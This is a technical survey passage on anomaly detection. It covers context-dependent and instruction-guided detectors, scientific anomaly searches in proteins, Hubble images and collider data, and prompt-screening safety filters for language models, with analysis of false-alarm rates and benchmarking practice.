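A scratch is a defect wherever it appears, but some anomalies depend on context. A runner, for example, is normal on a track and anomalous on a highway. Mishra and colleagues built a test for such anomalies from 1,026 real photographs in 15 categories, including parked cars, sofas and children playing. A photograph counts as anomalous because of the combination of subject and setting. The researchers also generated 23,000 labeled images for training.

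WinCLIP, which scored 91.8% on MVTec AD, had an AUROC of 55.2% here. Plain CLIP scored 41.2%, and AnomalyCLIP scored 60.1% after training on the generated images. Qwen2-VL, a general model with 2 billion parameters, reached 73.1% without any training for the task when asked to rate from 0 to 10 how normal each scene was. The prompt didn't mention that runners don't belong on highways, so this result is direct evidence of a learned prior. But the evidence is uneven. InternVL, with 1 billion parameters, scored 44.5% on the same prompt and 52.2% when asked how "typical" the scene was. Mishra and colleagues tested no larger general models.

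The paper's own detector, CC-CLIP, reached 80.2%. It uses CLIP to represent the subject, the setting and the whole scene separately, and learns how to combine these representations. Trained only on normal images, it reached 70.4%, lower than Qwen2-VL's score without any training images.

Mishra and colleagues also prove that a single representation of the whole image can make the task impossible. If images of a runner on a track and a runner on a highway have identical representations, any detector that uses those representations must give both images the same score and will be wrong about one. This result applies only if the representation discards the relevant difference, and a larger model may preserve it.

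The test measures knowledge of widely shared conventions, because the setting is visible in each picture and most people would agree on the label. Even so, CC-CLIP flagged a tent on the roof of an off-road vehicle, a common sight among campers. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that ideas of what is normal depend on culture and place, and that CLIP's training data may favour some of them. In other applications, the relevant context isn't in the picture. *Out of Context* (2026) argues that the same observation can be normal under one operating condition and anomalous under another, so detectors should judge it relative to the condition.

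### Does the score follow the instruction?

A user can supply the missing context in words. *Language-guided Open-world Video Anomaly Detection under Weak Supervision* (2025) introduces LaGoVAD, a video detector that takes a written definition of the anomaly with the footage. If the definition changes, the correct label for the same video can change.

Song and Lee (2026), in *Rethinking Open-World Video Anomaly Detection*, tested whether LaGoVAD uses the definition it is given. They compared the full detector with an earlier stage of the same network that never receives the definition. In a standard test with changing definitions on XD-Violence, a collection of violent scenes, the full detector had an AUROC of 85.9% and the earlier stage had 84.7%, so the definition made almost no difference.

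The standard test conceals this because it asks for two things at once. The detector must rank the requested event above normal footage and also above other anomalies. If normal frames make up a share $\omega$ of everything that the requested event is compared with, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \omega\,A_{\text{normal}} + (1-\omega)\,A_{\text{other}} .$$

On MSAD, another video collection, $\omega$ is 88.5%. LaGoVAD scored 89.9% against normal frames and 49.4% against other anomalies, for a combined score of 85.2%. A detector can thus score well overall while separating the requested anomalies from the others no better than chance.

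Song and Lee then removed the normal frames, so that a detector had to rank the requested event above other anomalies.

| Detector | UCF-Crime | XD-Violence | MSAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaGoVAD | 45.2% | 41.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion parameters | 61.3% | 66.5% | 67.4% |
| InternVL3, 8 billion parameters | 64.9% | 71.1% | 71.0% |
| DeCoS | 76.1% | 87.1% | 78.3% |

The two general models followed the definition better than LaGoVAD, which was built to do so. DeCoS, Song and Lee's method, did better still. It compares each frame with every definition on a list and subtracts the average score, which cancels out general evidence that something is wrong.

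The general models' advantage did not carry over to natural videos. In artificial clips with two events, made from XD-Violence, switching from the wrong definition to the right one raised InternVL3's AUROC by 36.2 points. In natural videos with several events, the same switch lowered InternVL3's AUROC by 2.6 points and Qwen3-VL's by 6.1, while raising DeCoS's by 36.1. The natural test has only 43 videos, and much larger models might do better, but it shows that a model can accept a definition as input without applying it.

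For many uses, a general model's default prior may be good enough. *Context-structured Video Anomaly Detection with Large Vision-Language Models* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2026) gave its detector no description of abnormal events. The detector examines the surroundings, objects and timing separately, and its results on two video benchmarks were competitive with existing methods. One benchmark was UCF-Crime, and most people would call a crime an anomaly without needing a definition.

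### What an instruction adds

Without an instruction, even the largest detector must give both companies the same scores for their shared footage of cars. Training on the web might show that far more people look for unusual driving than for new car models, but not which company is using the detector. A learned prior is partly a guess about what the user wants, and it works best when most users want the same thing.

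The user therefore still has to provide guidance, but can provide much less of it. Choosing one attribute out of 10,000 takes only about 13 bits, and the words "unusual beak" can convey that to a model that links them to the right attribute. An operator who wants to find traffic violations doesn't have to list them all if the model has learned the traffic rules. *ESOM* (2026) uses a language model to expand a short definition into a table of what counts as the anomaly, what looks similar but doesn't count, and when an event starts and ends. A user may still need to correct the table, because a general model has no access to a site's unwritten rules.

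In a model that follows instructions, the fixed weights $w_j$ from the earlier calculation, one for each type of anomaly, become weights $w_j(u)$ that depend on the instruction $u$. They still add up to 1 for any one instruction, so the trade-off between types of anomaly remains. The user can now shift weight between types with a sentence instead of a new dataset, but if the model misinterprets the sentence, it shifts weight to the wrong types.

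### Telling a learned prior from a supplied one

The cleanest test changes only the instruction and keeps the images and normal examples fixed. If the requested anomaly then ranks higher, the user's information is having an effect. Song and Lee point out that a change in the scores isn't enough, since new wording can change a model's scores without raising the rank of the right event.

A harder test would give the model an instruction that contradicts convention. For example, a user might explain that a highway is closed for a marathon, so runners are normal and cars are anomalous. A model that keeps flagging the runners is relying on its learned prior despite the instruction. This test could use the photographs that Mishra and colleagues collected, with the labels reversed.

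Testing a model on invented rules would isolate the user's contribution. If a factory decides today that a bag should contain three nuts, earlier training could not have taught the model that rule, so reliable detection must come from the instruction or from normal examples. A model that detects cracked bottles without a description of the defect or pictures of the product must be relying mostly on its training.

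If larger models supply more of the prior themselves, they should benefit less from being told about the task. Jiang and colleagues gave three InternVL2 models written descriptions of each product's normal features and possible defects. The benefit hardly changed with size: the average MMAD score rose by 5.7 points with 26 billion parameters, 6.8 with 40 billion and 5.4 with 76 billion. Most of the gain came from naming defects and products correctly. Scores for deciding whether a defect was present changed by +0.7, +5.6 and −1.6 points, with no clear trend. The models date from 2024 and cover a narrow range of sizes, so current models could give a different result.

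## What if nobody can say in advance what to look for?

An instruction helps only if somebody knows what to ask for. A scientist who hopes to discover something new can't describe it beforehand, and a company that runs a chatbot can't list every kind of input that might cause trouble. Both could look for whatever is unusual, but the scientific searches that have worked needed more guidance than that. The guidance was either weaker than a description of the anomaly or came only while the search was running.

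### Discovery without a description

Hoshen proposed scientific discovery as a grand challenge for anomaly detection, citing the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's remark that "discovery begins with the awareness of anomaly". Alexander Fleming, for example, discovered penicillin after noticing that bacteria in his dishes didn't grow near patches of mould. Some anomalies appear only in experiments designed to reveal them, but astronomy, particle physics and cell biology already have huge collections of data that may contain anomalies nobody has noticed.

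Factory engineers know roughly how their products fail, but Hoshen argues that scientists don't know which attribute the next discovery will appear in, and adds three more obstacles. A single study may combine images, spectra and written notes, while most detectors handle one type of data. No training set contains only normal examples. A scientific anomaly is an observation that conflicts with accepted theory, and it need not be rare. Mercury's orbit departed from Newton's theory in the same way year after year, so a density score fitted to past observations wouldn't have flagged it.

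As an easier first step, Hoshen asked in 2023, "What is the most anomalous image on ImageNet?" The data are all photographs, and powerful pretrained models exist for them, but there is no set of normal images and nothing to indicate which attributes matter. Nobody seems to have published an answer since.

In a collection of images, each attribute has its own most extreme image, such as the darkest photograph or the one with the most faces, and the data don't determine which of these matters most. This is a bigger difficulty than the statistical one of searching many attributes. ImageNet's standard training set has about 1.3 million images. If one attribute followed a bell curve, the most extreme image would typically lie about 5 standard deviations from the average. Across 1,000 such attributes, all independent, the figure would be about 6.2, so searching the other 999 only slightly increases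 how extreme a real anomaly must be to stand out.

A narrower question can be answered. Rozumnyi and colleagues searched ImageNet for images that belong to none of its classes, so they knew from the list of classes what to look for.

### Viral proteins among human ones

Hoshen's preliminary example of scientific anomaly detection comes from *Detecting Anomalous Proteins Using Deep Representations* (Michael-Pitschaze, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), which used human proteins as the normal data and viral proteins as the anomalies. The proteins were represented using ESM, a model trained on protein sequences much as language models are trained on text. A nearest-neighbour score detected the viral proteins with an AUROC of 98.7%. Hoshen suggests that such a method might one day detect unknown foreign proteins in the body.

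Viral proteins are easy anomalies to detect with ESM, however. In *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models*, Bigot, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) found a dominant direction in ESM's representations that reflects how well the model can fill in missing parts of a sequence. Ordinary cellular proteins lie at one end and random sequences at the other, with viral proteins in between. The training data contain relatively few viral proteins, which probably explains their position. A distance score can easily detect a shift along this direction. A human protein with one unusual function might shift much less.

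Larger ESM models shorten this direction by amounts that vary across virus families. Scaling could therefore make some families harder to detect with an unguided score, even though viral proteins as a group remain linearly separable from other proteins.

Even models trained with labels miss some important cases. *Protein Language Models Expose Viral Mimicry and Immune Escape* reports an AUROC of 99.7% for models trained to tell viral proteins from human ones. The models misclassified 3.9% of the sequences, and viral proteins made up a disproportionate share of the errors. Typical errors included proteins from viruses that infect only humans and proteins that provoke little immune response. A detector of foreign proteins would be most valuable for the ones the immune system overlooks, and these seem to be the hardest for the models too.

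Michael-Pitschaze and colleagues did something closer to discovery. They searched for human proteins that resemble prions, which are misfolded proteins that can cause disease. The search produced candidates for rare functions, and biologists would have to test those candidates in a laboratory.

### A search that changed its target

*Identifying Astrophysical Anomalies in 99.6 Million Source Cutouts* (O'Ryan and Gómez, 2025) describes a much larger search. The two European Space Agency researchers searched small images of 99.6 million objects in the Hubble Space Telescope archive for edge-on protoplanetary disks, which are disks of gas and dust around young stars. Seen from the side, the disks look like butterflies. Published samples contain no more than 25 of them.

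Their method is AnomalyMatch, which Gómez and O'Ryan (2025) introduce in *AnomalyMatch*. It works as follows:

1. The researchers label a few anomalies, here three images of disks, and a set of ordinary images. The ordinary ones included galaxies, star fields and camera artefacts.
2. A network trains on these labels and on about 99,000 unlabelled images. When it makes a confident prediction for a slightly altered copy of an unlabelled image, training pushes its prediction for a heavily altered copy to agree.
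3. The network ranks unlabelled images by anomaly score. A person labels some of the top-ranked ones, and the training repeats.

During these rounds, the network also gave high scores to colliding galaxies and to gravitational lenses, which are galaxies whose gravity bends the light of a more distant galaxy into an arc. The researchers found these interesting and labelled them anomalies too. By the end they had 1,400 labelled images, 375 of them anomalies. Scoring the whole archive took two and a half days. The researchers then looked at the 5,000 highest-scoring images, which showed 1,339 different objects. The table lists some of them.

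| Type of object | Found | Already in the literature |
|---|---|---|
| Merging galaxies | 629 | 212 |
| Gravitational lens candidates | 140 | 54 |
| Galaxies with other odd shapes | 164 | 60 |
| Ordinary galaxies and other false alarms | 163 | 60 |
| Jellyfish galaxies, which trail streams of gas | 35 | 17 |
| Objects that defied classification | 43 | 0 |
| Lensed quasars | 5 | 5 |
| Edge-on protoplanetary disks | 2 | 2 |

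The search produced 86 new lens candidates, which still need confirmation, but no new protoplanetary disks. O'Ryan and Gómez explain that Hubble photographs only the targets astronomers choose, so disks rarely appear in its images by accident. Of the 1,339 objects, 12% were false alarms. Nobody knows how many anomalies the search missed among the other 99 million images.

The results closely reflect the labels. Mergers made up 47% of the labelled anomalies and 47% of the objects found, although they are also fairly common in the sky. But the network also gave high scores to mergers, lenses and lensed quasars before anyone had labelled examples of them. Some of the false alarms were strange star fields and camera artefacts. O'Ryan and Gómez point out that these are unusual compared with the rest of the archive but of limited value to astronomers. A person had to decide which of the rare objects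 were interesting.

Other tools start without any examples. Astronomaly, from 2021, first ranks objects by rarity and then adjusts the ranking based on a user's ratings. With either tool, a person can only rate objects that the early rankings place near the top, so an object in ten-millionth place is unlikely to get a label, however interesting it is.

Preparing the data also narrowed the search. The images were greyscale and came from a single colour filter, so an object with an ordinary shape but an unusual colour couldn't stand out. The largest galaxies filled the frame, showed little detail and got low scores. *A Meta-Analysis of the Anomaly Detection Problem (2015)* argues that without labels, users can specify what they are looking for only through their choice of features. Partly for this reason, it predicts that irrelevant features will do even more damage in anomaly detection than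 in supervised learning.

### A bump at an unknown mass

Particle physicists have a prior about where a discovery would appear, even when they don't know what it would look like. Suppose a collision in an accelerator creates an unknown heavy particle, which immediately decays into two sprays of ordinary particles, called jets. The combined mass of the jets will be close to the mass of the unknown particle. Many such collisions would add a bump near that mass to an otherwise smooth background.

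*Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Irrelevant Features* (Freytsis, Perelstein and San, 2023) explains why physicists don't search all their data at once for anything that contradicts the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles. The data are too large and complex. The theory's predictions also depend on elaborate simulations, so any error in a simulation could look like a discovery.

Physicists instead choose a window of masses and train a classifier to tell the events inside it from those just outside, using properties other than mass. If background events have the same properties inside and outside the window, only a new particle can produce a real difference. This is the earlier method of comparing an unlabelled sample with a clean one, with events at neighbouring masses as the clean sample.

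Freytsis and colleagues tested this on simulated collisions. The window and its surroundings contained about 250,000 events, of which about 760 came from an invented particle. Four properties helped to identify these events. The researchers then added columns of random numbers, because physicists who don't know what they're looking for can't tell which measurements are irrelevant. They measured success by

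$$\text{significance improvement} = \frac{\text{true positive rate}}{\sqrt{\text{false positive rate}}} .$$

The square root appears because chance fluctuations in the background grow with the square root of its size. A classifier that keeps 35% of the signal and 0.25% of the background scores $0.35/0.05 = 7$. In this test, the signal started at about 2.2 times the size of a typical fluctuation. A sevenfold improvement would raise that to about 15, above the 5 that physicists usually require before they announce a discovery.

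A neural network and a set of boosted decision trees did about equally well without the random columns. Adding 16 of them made the network nearly useless, but the trees still reached an improvement of about 7. Freytsis and colleagues found the same contrast for a method that estimates probability densities inside and outside the window. With 16 random columns, the neural version did no better than chance, while the tree-based version did almost as well as it had without them.

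A decision tree splits the data on one column at a time and chooses the split that helps most, so it can ignore columns that don't help. But it needs a measure of what helps, which the classifier gets from the contrast between the window and its surroundings. The test also favoured trees because each useful property had its own column. When Freytsis and colleagues made two of the useful properties depend on the mass, random columns worsened the tree-based density method's results more than before, though it still did far better than the neural one.

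So the physicist doesn't need to know the particle's mass or exactly how it decays, only that it will produce a bump. This method would miss a new phenomenon spread evenly over all masses, because such a phenomenon would change both sides of the comparison equally. Physicists at ATLAS, a large experiment at CERN's accelerator, have published searches of this type.

### Screening prompts before a reply

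Companies that run language models have a similar problem with inputs they didn't anticipate. Barkley and colleagues, who also found that detection improves with model size, propose screening each prompt after the model has processed it but before it starts to reply. Their detector, ReSCOPED, scores the representations the model has computed, and the system can then refuse an unusual prompt or send it elsewhere. For Qwen3-4B, scoring takes about 5.4 milliseconds on one graphics card. The detector can also score a prompt word by word, although the first few scores are unstable.

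In their demonstration, Barkley and colleagues set the threshold above 99% of normal scores, which gives a false positive rate of about 1%. With Qwen3-4B, ReSCOPED had an AUROC of 90.0% for detecting requests that a virtual assistant doesn't support, and 94.9% for distinguishing other kinds of text from film reviews. They did not test harmful prompts. Even with an AUROC of 90%, the detector would catch only about 30% of the unsupported requests at this threshold if the scores for normal and unsupported requests follow bell curves of equal width.

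Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, apply the same idea to safety. Most safety filters train on examples of harmful text, so they may fail on new kinds of harm. Ganguly and colleagues' method, T3, fits a detector to about 40,000 safe prompts and flags whatever departs from them. Three pretrained models each turn a prompt into a representation, and T3 reduces each representation to four numbers:

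- **Precision and density.** T3 draws a ball around each safe reference prompt, just large enough to reach its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the other reference prompts. Precision records whether the new prompt falls inside any of these balls, and density reflects how many of them contain it.
- **Recall and coverage.** T3 also draws a ball around the new prompt, reaching its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the prompts under test. Recall is the share of reference prompts inside this ball, and coverage records whether it contains any at all.

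A standard density model, fitted to safe prompts, then scores the resulting 12 numbers. On offensive social media posts, one such model had an AUROC of 98.9%, compared with 72.8% for a similar baseline that used a full representation of the text. This fits the argument that too many attributes make detectors worse, although T3 also had the advantage of three pretrained models instead of one.

The table shows results for the version of T3 that uses a one-class support vector machine. PolyGuard is a safety filter trained on labelled examples.

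| Benchmark and type of harmful text | T3, AUROC | Safe prompts T3 flags when it catches 95% of harmful ones | PolyGuard, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval, offensive posts | 99.4% | 2.0% | 78.3% |
| CivilComments, toxic comments | 96.8% | 17.2% | 79.0% |
| AdvBench, direct harmful requests | 95.8% | 17.3% | 86.7% |
| HarmBench, a broader set of harmful requests | 81.0% | 58.5% | 86.0% |
| BeaverTails, harmful questions | 60.8% | 87.6% | 80.7% |
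| XSTest, harmful requests that resemble safe ones | 58.0% | 87.6% | 80.1% |

T3 is much better than PolyGuard at detecting offensive and toxic posts, and better on the direct requests in AdvBench, but worse on the last three benchmarks in the table. T3's other version does better than this one on BeaverTails (72.8%) and XSTest (67.9%) but worse on HarmBench (75.8%), so the better version also depends on the type of anomaly.

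In the hardest test, the normal data were chatbot replies that people had preferred, and the anomalies were the replies they had rejected. Every method scored about 50%. A preferred reply and its rejected alternative sometimes differed by a single word, and even the preferred ones contained profanity. Ganguly and colleagues conclude that their approach works when safe and harmful text occupy separate regions and fails when they overlap. They recommend combining it with a method that reasons about the user's intent.

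The high scores may partly reflect differences in length, style and subject between the harmful and safe examples. The harmful examples came from each benchmark, while the safe ones came from collections of instructions written for chatbots, and even a harmless social media post differs from an instruction in these ways. The same problem affects T3's results in other languages. After fitting on English prompts alone, T3 detected toxic text in 14 languages with an AUROC of about 98%. Ganguly and colleagues interpret this as evidence of a pattern of harm that all the languages share. But if the safe prompts in the test were all in English, T3 could also have been detecting unfamiliar languages. Testing it on harmless German questions would help show whether it was.

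OR-Bench is a better check of false alarms because it contains safe prompts that look risky. When set to catch 95% of the harmful prompts there, the two versions of T3 flagged 22.2% and 25.2% of the safe ones. LlamaGuard, a filter trained on labelled examples, flagged 14.8%.

T3 is fast enough to run continuously. Checking a reply after every 20 tokens (words or parts of words) added 1.5% to 6% to the running time.

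### Nine hits among ten thousand alarms

Suppose a service receives a million inputs, ten of which are anomalies. A detector that catches 90% of anomalies at a false positive rate of 1% finds nine of the ten. It also flags about 10,000 normal inputs. If $\pi$ is the share of anomalies, the share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi\cdot\text{TPR}}{\pi\cdot\text{TPR}+(1-\pi)\cdot\text{FPR}} = \frac{9}{9+10{,}000} \approx 0.09\% .$$

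A reviewer who spent one minute on each alarm would need about four working weeks to find the nine hits. Yet the detector is excellent by the usual measure, AUROC, which is about 99.5% if its scores follow bell curves of equal width.

T3's thresholds in the table would produce even more alarms. If ten prompts in a million were harmful, catching 95% of them would mean about 20,000 false alarms at the false-alarm rate for OffensEval and 585,000 at the rate for HarmBench.

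Rare anomalies may also be harder for T3 to detect, because recall and coverage depend on the other prompts under test. In a batch with many similar harmful prompts, each one has close neighbours, so its ball is small and may contain no safe reference prompts. A single harmful prompt among safe ones has more distant neighbours, so its ball is larger and more likely to contain reference prompts, which would make the prompt seem normal. A benchmark with hundreds of harmful examples could therefore overstate how well T3 detects a harmful prompt that occurs once in 100,000.

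The Hubble search avoided the flood of false alarms by examining only the top 0.005% of its ranking. Astronomers can do this because they don't need to find every lens. The same cut-off on a million prompts would leave 50 to read, and a safety team can't assume that the ten dangerous ones are among them.

A second, slower and more careful check can help. If it also catches 90% of anomalies at a 1% false positive rate, and its errors are unrelated to the first detector's, about eight hits and 100 false alarms remain. But both checks may flag the same strange, harmless prompts, in which case the second removes fewer false alarms.

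For half of all alarms to be correct in this example, the false positive rate would have to be about one in 110,000. If a detector raises no false alarms on $n$ normal inputs, we can be 95% confident that its true false positive rate is below about $3/n$. To confirm that low a rate, the service would therefore need to test about 330,000 normal inputs without a single false alarm.

### Results for each type of anomaly

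Anyone who relies on a large model to flag unexpected inputs should first find out which kinds its developers tested. Barkley and colleagues' results cover unsupported requests and unfamiliar kinds of text, so they provide little evidence about dangerous requests on a familiar subject.

An average over many tests can hide how much a detector's performance varies between them. T3's average AUROC over 12 benchmarks of toxic and harmful text is 87%, but its results range from 58% to 99%. *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* demonstrates the problem using a deliberately crude detector called Quantiles, which counts how many of an input's features fall in the lowest or highest 5% of the normal range. On ADBench's 57 datasets, Quantiles had the second-best average rank of five methods, ahead of two based on neural networks, though the differences between Quantiles and the other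 methods were not statistically significant.

Yet Quantiles can't detect some simple anomalies. If normal points form a ring, a point at the centre is plainly anomalous, but both its coordinates are average, so it gets the lowest possible anomaly score. Testing methods on each type of anomaly separately is more informative. On ADBench's artificial data, nearest neighbours did best on anomalies far from all normal data. Local Outlier Factor, which compares the density around each point with the density around its neighbours, did best on points that are unusual only compared with nearby points.

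The paper proposes grouping applications into scenarios that share a type of anomaly, a type of data and a main goal, and comparing detectors only within each scenario. In scientific discovery, the measure of success could reward variety, because ten different kinds of anomaly are more valuable than ten examples of one. By that measure, a list that is half mergers would score lower. When people deliberately hide anomalies, as in fraud, the paper recommends putting precision first, since every alarm takes up an investigator's time. One objection is that with so many scenarios, researchers could pick whichever one makes their method look best. The paper's answer is that the measures for each scenario should be fixed in advance.

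False positive rates should also be reported separately for different groups of normal inputs. Suppose 5% of users write in a language missing from the normal data, and the detector flags 40% of their prompts but only 0.5% of everyone else's. The overall false positive rate is about 2.5%, even though the service is nearly unusable for those users.

Users should also ask whether the developers held out whole types of anomaly. If examples of every type influenced the training, the choice of representation or the threshold, the test measures performance only on familiar types. DevNet, for instance, gave high scores to the defects in its training data and almost zero to new ones. In a stricter test, developers leave out one type at a time, make every design decision without it, and then measure how well the system detects it. The lowest of these results is a better guide to new anomalies than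 the average, although a new anomaly may still differ from every type tested.

Randomly splitting the data doesn't achieve this, because it usually puts examples of each type on both sides. It can also leave a rare type out of the test set. If a type has three examples and each has an even chance of going into the test set, there is a one-in-eight chance that none of them will. Good results on only a few examples are also uncertain. A detector that catches all ten examples of a type could still have a true detection rate as low as 74%, at the same 95% confidence.
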